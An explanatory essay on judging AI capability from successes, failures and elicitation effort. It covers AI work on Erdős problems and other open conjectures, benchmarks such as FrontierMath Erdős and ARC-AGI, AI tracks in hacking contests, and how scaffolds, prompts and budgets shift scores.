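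This is good evidence about the 13 problems but much weaker evidence about the other 687, because a method that can solve only easy problems will return only easy ones. The lack of confirmed solutions to the 687 is not strong evidence that AI could not solve them, either. Aletheia gave one response to each problem, and the team did not have enough experts to grade the 488 responses that the automatic checker had rejected, so a correct proof could have been among them. When the team wrote its paper in January 2026, the site listed 483 of its 1,179 problems as solved. By late summer it listed 565 of 1,217. People, AI systems and searches of old journals all contributed to that rise, so evidently many more of the problems could still be solved in January.

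### The unit distance conjecture

On 16 April 2026 Bloom published a blog post listing ten Erdős problems that mathematicians had studied intensively, often for decades. He was replying to some people who, after success on neglected problems, supposed that every Erdős problem was trivial and that nobody had bothered with it. An AI solved one of the ten about a month later.

The unit distance problem, which dates from 1946, is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best upper bound, proved in 1984, is of order n^(4/3). On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some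 fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof and reflections by nine mathematicians. In their version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it does not shrink as n grows.

Erdős's grid can be read as a set of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, so their square roots occur very often as distances in the grid. Rescaling the grid turns one of these distances into one unit. The model replaced the numbers a + bi with the integers of larger and larger number systems, called number fields, but kept building the distances from the same set of primes. It then mapped the points back onto the plane.

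This problem was well known. Noga Alon, who works in the area, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, as did most experts, so Bloom thinks most of the human effort probably went into proving it. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

At least one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample, using number fields of limited size, or "degree". He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea intimidating, and in his experience it often fails. Will Sawin explains that with the most natural generalization of Erdős's method, every number field gives the same bound as the original grid, so people had no sign that trying larger ones would help.

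Melanie Matchett Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had started looking a month earlier and spent about as long on it as they spent studying the AI's. She adds that they had no particular reason to try. Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against her view, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Even if she is right, someone would have had to assemble the right experts and have them work on the less popular side of the question. Arul Shankar says the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample.

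Bloom suspects that Erdős grew more confident as decades passed without a better construction. Erdős was treating a, the chance of a serious attempt in the earlier formula, as high because the problem was famous. But a was probably much lower for attempts to *disprove* the conjecture, so the lack of a better construction was weaker evidence that the conjecture was true.

### Does the Jacobian counterexample fit?

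In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The Jacobian determinant of a map given by polynomials measures how the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map, in three dimensions and of degree 7, meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. This refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

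The case resembles the unit distance problem in that both conjectures were famous and each was disproved by a construction. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, remarks that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Plausibly, then, fewer people had searched in three dimensions, but interest is only a rough guide to effort. This case has no testimony like that of the nine mathematicians about where the work on unit distances had gone, so the parallel is a reasonable guess.

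Neglected disproofs can't explain most of what AI has done. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The papers that disclosed a substantive use of AI dealt with 717 named open problems, and their authors reported fully resolving 510 of them, 329 with proofs and 181 with disproofs.

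Daniel Litt, another of the nine, suggests a broader explanation. Human mathematicians pick a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI work has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. He calls this a vast expansion of the attention that mathematical problems receive. It would also explain why Bloom's website mattered so much. The Erdős problems had been spread over more than a thousand papers, and the website put them in one place, where anybody could try all of them.

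### Missing failures

A tester who tries an AI on a whole list of problems produces many failures, and outsiders rarely hear about them. Jin and colleagues' figures work out to 71% of problems fully resolved, but that rate describes published papers, and people seldom write a paper about a problem on which their AI made no progress.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, discussed the quality of the evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists four complaints from the lecture and adds a fifth.

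Tao's best-known complaint is reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried. He also objected that announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the computing used, so readers cannot tell what resources a result required. He added that mathematically skilled users may have steered a model towards the answer through prompts they never published, and that the solution, or much of it, may already have been in the literature the model trained on (contamination), as with Problem 333. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so it is hard to say when AI first became able to prove a given result, or which current models are better at it.

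A correct proof shows that some AI system could do the task with some amount of money and help, however many failures its makers left unreported. Those failures matter when estimating the chance that AI will solve the next problem, or when deciding what to conclude if no laboratory has announced a solution to a problem. Wood wrote that the unit distance result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

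*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, argues that any assessment of such a result should consider the resources used, the human interventions and the history of review. Feng and colleagues had already done some of this, and on Tao's advice they highlighted their 137 wrong answers.

### Tests with a fixed list

One remedy is to choose the problems before running the models and report on all of them. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The agent worked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The 353 were the statements that volunteers had so far translated into Lean, so nobody had selected them for difficulty or interest. Some were fragments or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count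 seven different problems among the nine successes, and say that the agent settled four of them unambiguously. Even with a complete list, the headline rate of 2.5% therefore depends on what counts as a separate problem and what counts as settling it.

The First Proof project avoids uncertainty about whether a solution exists by using problems from mathematicians' current research that the contributors have solved but whose proofs they have not published. In the second round, in 2026, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credited the best system with six or seven, as referees can differ over what counts as a pass.

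The third round took place in October with ten new problems. First Proof (2026) gave each system 24 hours and no human input, and deducted marks for wrong answers so that leaving a problem blank would score better than answering it wrongly. The best entry, a scaffold called ProofCouncil built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888 in total. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each score was two higher than in the previous round. Because every problem has a known proof of at most 12 pages, nobody can excuse a failure by saying the problem may have no answer. But this restriction may also make the problems too easy to show much about the strongest systems, and between them the entrants solved all ten.

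FrontierMath Erdős tests models on harder problems. From the 652 problems then open on his site, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. It gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It has no internet connection or human guidance, but it can use mathematical software and a store of 476,000 papers dating from 2022 or earlier.

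Of the first five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, scored 0%.

Two successes in 68 is close enough to none that one might put the difference down to luck. If the problems were random draws, a model with the same average success rate as Astra would score zero about 13% of the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra again on the same problems, with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved both of those problems every time:

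| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A model as good as Astra at problems 74 and 126 would very likely have solved at least one of them, so Astra's lead is probably real.

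The table also shows how much a score depends on the budget. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. Astra disproved it during the official run, at a cost of $405. The run could spend that much because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software used a cheaper model's rates. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the cost and did not count the solution. With a limit of $500, the score for the same run would have been three problems solved.

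Astra's further attempts brought its total to 5 of 68 problems and cost over $220,000 in all. It made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 problems, an average of about three, and all 172 attempts failed. If Astra could solve a problem one time in three, which is how often it solved problems 548 and 571, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The true rates for those two may well be lower than one in three, since each would have counted as a failure if its one successful run had failed. The same model could probably solve a few more of the 56 with more runs, but the failures make it unlikely that it could reliably solve many of them.

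Failures on this test may also have less to do with mathematics than they seem to. The original proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof depended on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. If a model had spent $300 finding an argument of that kind, no money would have been left to write it in an acceptable form.

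### The results of autumn 2026

Epoch AI published those first scores, the best of which was 3%, on 1 September. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions, counting work by anyone, with or without AI, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Many of the 17 came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the results and repaired fourteen. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372, a smaller share than disproofs made up in Jin and colleagues' survey.

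The release addresses some of Tao's complaints. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so a success rate can be calculated. The model produced a result on about 9% of the problems and a full solution on about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, but the two figures are comparable only if the two sets of problems were equally hard. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, which leaves less room for hidden human guidance. But OpenAI supplied prompts for only ten results, and outsiders could not run the model on their own problems.

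Failures have to be counted when estimating what a result costs. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000, a range that includes the $300 limit for FrontierMath Erdős. But that estimate covers only the successful attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per result. Adamczewski and Bloom's official run cost about $10,000 per solution.

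So a much larger budget per attempt is probably not the main reason for the jump from 3% to a quarter. OpenAI used a different model, and it could publish a proof in ordinary language without waiting for a Lean version. The 17 solutions also include successes by anyone, after any number of attempts, while the benchmark allows each model one try. The figures do not show how much each difference contributed.

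Other results that autumn are even harder to compare with the benchmark. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof appeared as a Lean file, reportedly 17 million lines long. The same day Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. In September OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents to prove an easier version of that result, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu, who records all three results, gives no budget for any of them and no count of earlier failures.

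Anthropic's two models scored 0% on FrontierMath Erdős less than three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The two results are consistent, because those models worked alone with $300 a problem, while Alpöge is an expert who was using internal models. But anyone who took the September scores as a limit on what Claude could contribute to mathematics would have been badly wrong.

It is harder to judge whether AI can solve a conjecture that no laboratory has mentioned. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI's internal model can solve it, and that a model with the ability would succeed in 80% of serious attempts. If the conjecture was among the 4,000 and no solution appeared, their estimate should fall from 10% to about 2%. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it was among them, the lack of a solution should lower the estimate only to about 9.3%. To make the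 larger revision, they would need to know which problems OpenAI had tried.

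## Competitions and prizes that get attempts made

Outsiders can rarely find out which open problems an AI laboratory has tried. A contest encourages attempts by offering a reward, and outsiders can see those attempts because the organizers publish the tasks and the date and list the entrants with their scores. If nobody solves a task, outsiders still know that people tried. In the formula for an empty record, a is then close to 1, and the remaining unknown is d, the chance that a serious attempt with a capable model would have succeeded under the contest's rules.

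*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers offer bounties to people who find bias or safety problems in their systems, as software companies already do for security flaws. The reasoning was that more scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will verify or refute a claim about a system. The same reasoning applies to the claim that AI can't do something, since a prize rewards people for proving it wrong.

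Contest problems are also usually new, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. In many contests people attempt the same problems, which helps in interpreting an AI's failures. If most of the human teams also failed to solve a puzzle, it was probably just hard.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, who write proofs for six new problems over two days. MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competitions, gave the 2025 problems to six publicly available models, and none scored high enough for a bronze medal.

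*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a serious attempt. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and then judged them itself in a knockout tournament. Two people independently graded the winning proof without knowing which model had written it. The team did this four times and averaged the scores. GPT-5 came first with 16 of the 42 points, three short of bronze, and its 24 answers cost about $200. One judge looked at some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

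*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) got gold-level scores from three of the same models by putting them in a loop of solving, checking and repairing. From the earlier results alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that no public model was capable of an Olympiad medal.

In the loop, the model first writes a solution, with instructions to be rigorous and to give partial results rather than guesses. It then reviews and improves its own work. A second prompt has the model act as a verifier, which goes through the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps without trying to fix them. An optional step removes mistaken items from this list. The model then repairs the proof and sends the new version back to the verifier. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes all five checks, and rejects it if serious faults keep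 turning up.

With this loop, each of the three models solved five of the six problems. The table includes a later contest for university students.

| Contest | Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | about 85.7% |
| Olympiad | Grok 4 | 21.4% | about 85.7% |
| Olympiad | GPT-5 | 38.1% | about 85.7% |
| University contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 94.5% |

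The Olympiad scores without the loop are MathArena's best-of-32 results. A score of 85.7% is 36 points, one more than the total for five complete solutions.

Part of the gap comes from a limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 of them in one reply. Even a trivial fact can take a few thousand tokens to prove, and Huang and Yang found that the limit was too low for a typical Olympiad problem and that the first step almost always reached it. The second step gave the model a fresh allowance to continue its work. They say Grok 4 and GPT-5 were under similar but less explicit limits.

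Writing 32 proofs doesn't get around such a limit, because each proof starts over with the same allowance. Over MathArena's four runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each wrote 128 proofs for problem 2 and 128 for problem 6, and none of the proofs they selected scored a point. In the loop, each model missed only one of the six problems, so each must have solved at least one of those two. The failures in MathArena's extra runs were correlated, like those in the 100 runs of a single method in the earlier example.

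The loop is not the only difference between the two sets of Olympiad scores. MathArena fixed the number of proofs in advance, while Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution. Their procedure takes as few as seven calls to the model when a proof needs no repairs, but repairs and restarts add to that, so it is unclear which approach used more computing. MathArena's judges also did not grade Huang and Yang's proofs. Grok 4's MathArena score is uncertain too. Huang and Yang quote it as 21.4%, but Balunovic and colleagues' paper gives the model 5 points out of 42, or 12%. Many of Grok 4's first replies gave an answer with no explanation, so its low score may partly reflect a failure to attempt proofs.

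The university contest is a better comparison because MathArena ran the test and the contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, so they can't have tuned the loop to its problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third among 434 human entrants with the loop and 92nd without it. Most of the Olympiad gap was therefore probably real, and MathArena's first result reflected a limit of best-of-32 selection, not of the models.

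OpenAI and Google DeepMind also announced that their experimental models had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold, with a single submission each. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even this was uninformative because, by bad luck, none of the problems was of intermediate difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated five of that year's problems at 25 or less and the sixth at 50.

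Earlier AI systems had already solved a problem rated 30 and one rated 40, so when the new models solved the five easier problems, they mainly showed a gain in reliability. Their failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The contest had no problems of difficulty between those five and the sixth, so nobody learned whether the new models could solve a problem rated 35 or 40.

### Hacking contests

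In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI systems, opened AI tracks in two "capture the flag" contests to draw in outsiders. Teams in these contests solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. Palisade paid only $7,500 in bounties across the two.

The first contest had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, four of the AI teams solved 19 puzzles, and the best finished in the top 5% of all teams. The second was much larger, with nearly 18,000 human players and 62 harder puzzles. The best of four AI entrants solved 20 and came 859th, in roughly the top 10%. Many of the second contest's puzzles required connecting to an outside machine, but most AI entrants had built their systems to work locally. Some of the 42 puzzles may therefore have gone unsolved more because of the software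 than the models.

One competing team, CAI, spent about 500 hours building its own system, while another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing tools. Even if CAI had won all the bounty money, it would have earned $15 an hour, so money can't have been its main reason for entering. A contest can attract far more work than its prizes pay for, but organizers can't count on that.

Anthropic entered its model Claude in the first of these contests and in six others that year. Claude also solved 19 of the 20 puzzles but finished only 30th of 161 teams, partly because the researcher running it was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. If it had started on time, it would have come 22nd, ahead of every other AI team. No AI team solved the remaining puzzle, which was also the one the fewest human teams solved, about 14%.

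Claude did much worse in April 2025. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF, one of the harder contests, "despite numerous attempts", and nothing the following week in the qualifying round for DEF CON, where the best teams in the world compete. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. These results are fairly good evidence that Claude, as Anthropic was running it, was well below the level of elite teams. A month earlier it had solved 32 of 41 puzzles in a contest aimed at high schools, as well as the 19 in Palisade's contest. Those successes were a rough positive control, since they showed that Anthropic's methods could get Claude to solve puzzles of this general kind.

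Giving Claude more time might not have helped much. In a June contest between technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and only two more in the next two days.

Some of Claude's other failures had little to do with its skill at security. In one network defense contest, Anthropic's staff accidentally gave it an outdated tool for running commands. In a later round, Claude could never log on to one server because the server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters to everyone who connected. The animation filled up the limited amount of text that Claude could take in at once. Anthropic's software then gave a summary of the animation to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record that it was supposed to be logging on. A table of results would show only that Claude had failed to secure the server.

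### Did ARC scores stay low for lack of effort?

The AI researcher François Chollet began ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests. In the first two, a solver uses a few examples to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy, but language models did very badly for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that their scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

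One possible explanation for the low scores on ARC-AGI was that too few people had tried. In June 2024 the organizers launched the ARC Prize, which offered about $1 million in total, including a grand prize for a score of 85%. The contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries (ARC Prize, 2024). The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, which suggests that earlier scores had been low partly because people hadn't worked on the problem enough. At least seven well-funded startups also changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI.

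But nobody reached 85%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the same kind of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The prize alone can't explain a jump from 5% to 75.7% within a year between two models from the same company. The earlier scores were probably low mainly because the models were weaker. Weaker models and less effort are overlapping explanations, though, since OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The Decoder later reported that laboratories had begun tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic after o3's result, so a later model's higher score can be partly the result of more effort on the test.

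ARC Prize then moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, after checking that untrained people could solve every task in it. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the best scored 24%. A year later the best score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen won the first grand prize in the contest's history.

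More people tried in 2026, when 8,466 teams entered ARC Prize's two contests, but they also had better models to build on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs for transforming the grids, and another reviewed their answers. Frieder credits the score to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single one.

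A much smaller 2026 entry, with 76 million parameters, gives some idea of how much new methods could do without better language models, because its makers trained it from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, while the previous year's winner scored 24% on the private puzzles. The comparison is loose because the puzzles differ, but it suggests that better methods alone could raise scores by perhaps ten points, and that most of the rise to 91% depended on a stronger language model.

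### A low score from the scaffold

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple video games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores well by finishing in few moves. The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised it to 7.78%.

OpenAI found that score puzzling because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the scaffold, the software around the model (ARC Prize calls it a harness). The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarized older material when the record grew too long.

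Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema for *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan its moves inside the program.

| Model | Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
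| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | official | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | keeps reasoning between moves | semi-private | 99.9% |

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 95.4% with no change to the model. Some of that gain came because Zeng and colleagues took any game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games in advance. Even so, a model that scores 95% with any scaffold has far more of the relevant ability than 13% suggests. NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar rise on the public games for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from a 30% baseline to 100%.

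A stronger model also made a large difference. With the official scaffold and the semi-private games, which developers can't study in advance, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra needed less help, but keeping its reasoning between moves still added 37 points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this run also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison attributes the whole difference to the model, although the scaffold also changed.

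According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. This rule is sensible for testing how well a model copes with something unfamiliar. To find out whether AI can play these games at all, though, a purpose-built scaffold is legitimate elicitation, as long as it doesn't contain the answers.

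By late November 2026, the three tests had little left to measure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. But with the official scaffold, GPT-6.2 scores 70.3% on the third test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The organizers plan a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### What a contest null leaves open

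A long list of entrants can make a null result look stronger than it is. In Palisade's second contest, 859th place was in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones, so about half the listed teams had done nothing. The active teams may also not be very independent of each other. ARC Prize pays leading teams to open-source their entries halfway through its ARC-AGI-3 contest, with $37,500 in the first such round. This spreads good ideas quickly, but it probably also gives many later entries the same weaknesses.

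The size of the prize affects who takes part. A prize of a few thousand dollars will attract people who already have a suitable system or who enjoy the contest, as it did for Palisade. It is unlikely to pay for months of new work, so if all of Palisade's entrants had done badly, their results would have been only weak evidence about what a determined group could do.

ARC Prize also limits computing, because Chollet and his colleagues count efficiency as part of intelligence. Running the same test without the limit can show what abilities it hides. In 2024 a parallel leaderboard allowed large commercial models and 1,000 times the computing, but until o3 its scores stayed close to those of the contest, so the limit was apparently not holding entrants back. It mattered much more in 2025, when the winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 a task. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at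 $2.20 a task and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a task.

Suppose someone in late 2025 thought there was a 50% chance that existing systems could solve half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at some price. If such a system had only a 10% chance of doing so within the contest's limits, then learning that no entry did so should have lowered that belief to about 47%. The same result was strong evidence that nobody could yet do it for 20 cents a task.

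The rules can also keep out the strongest models. ARC Prize entries must run offline on hardware that the organizers provide, so nobody can enter a model available only as an online service. In the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, the best entry scored 72.56% and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The organizers announced this on 4 December, less than three weeks after GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the same benchmark outside the contest.

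## How testers' effort changes a model's score

A contest's rules limit how much help a model gets. Testers who write their own rules must also choose a limit, and that choice can change a score more than switching to a newer model does. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a tester obtained and the score that better elicitation would obtain from the same model. Nobody can observe the whole gap, because the best methods may still be unknown. But if repeating a test on the same model with more effort raises the score, the gap was at least as large as the increase.

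### Ways to help a model

The easiest help for testers to give is a clearer prompt or a few worked examples, which show the model what they want. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, retested several models on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark from Meta. On one set of tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 out of 1 with 20 tries at each task. When they added one sentence stating what a solution had to achieve, the score rose to 0.72.

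Asking for step-by-step reasoning takes only a little more effort. It lets a model build on its own intermediate results, which it can't do if it must answer at once. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues tried this on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One of them, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements about who is lying and asks whether the last person tells the truth. With the standard prompt, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When the prompt included examples that worked through the reasoning, scores rose with model size, from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest, with no extra training.

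Larger models were much better at this skill, but only when they could write out the steps. A plot of only the standard results would have been flat, and a reader would have concluded that making models larger did not help. Even with the new prompt, the smallest model did no better than guessing, so the prompt was not simply giving the answers away.

Longer reasoning does not always raise a model's score. In its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic varied how long the model could reason on four sets of biology questions, and scores improved on only one set.

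Tools let a model run a program and see the result instead of guessing it. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested models on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level security puzzles. They installed software that the model had been trying to use, and their best system solved 81 of 85 puzzles, compared with 78 without the extra software. The difference was small, probably because the model could already run ordinary commands.

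A scaffold controls what the model remembers, when it plans and what happens to its replies. Scaffolds accounted for the Olympiad gains and for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Even the handling of reply formats can matter. When Turtayev and colleagues removed a feature that forced the model's replies into a valid format, their system solved 73 puzzles instead of 81.

More runs let the model start over and try a different approach. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, based on one attempt. The score rose to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts.

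With a larger token budget, a model can keep working after a standard test would have stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a security exercise called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the exercise until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

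Fine-tuning, or further training on tasks like those in the test, changes the model itself. It usually costs the most, and its effect is hard to isolate. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much training on public puzzles raised o3's ARC-AGI score, because o3 was also a new kind of model.

### The same test with more effort

The best-known retests date from 2024 and early 2025, and their models are long out of date. They are still useful as history because they show how far off a first score can be. Comparisons between scores need some care, since people often quote pairs from different models or different versions of the test.

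Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) introduced a benchmark in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* and concluded that language models had some way to go before they would do well on it. Their prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format and allowed no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime, a scaffold that gave models tools, up to 16 steps and automatic checking. The table shows scores on the set of tasks with the largest gain.

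| Model | Meta's score | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | not tested | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not tested | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The rise from 5% to 100% is therefore a fair comparison of two GPT-4 Turbo scores. Extra tries with Meta's prompt account for little of it. Naptime barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the scaffold was not solving the tasks by itself. But Glazunov and Brand expected the sentence that helped Gemini 1.5 Flash to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score may be partly due to the prompt.

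On another set of tasks, the quoted rise from 0.24 to 0.76 makes the gain from Naptime look much larger than it was. The 0.76 belongs to GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must have come from another model. Glazunov and Brand had also made successes easier to detect, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32. After they removed an unintended easy solution that they had found in many of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 tries without Naptime and 0.55 with it.

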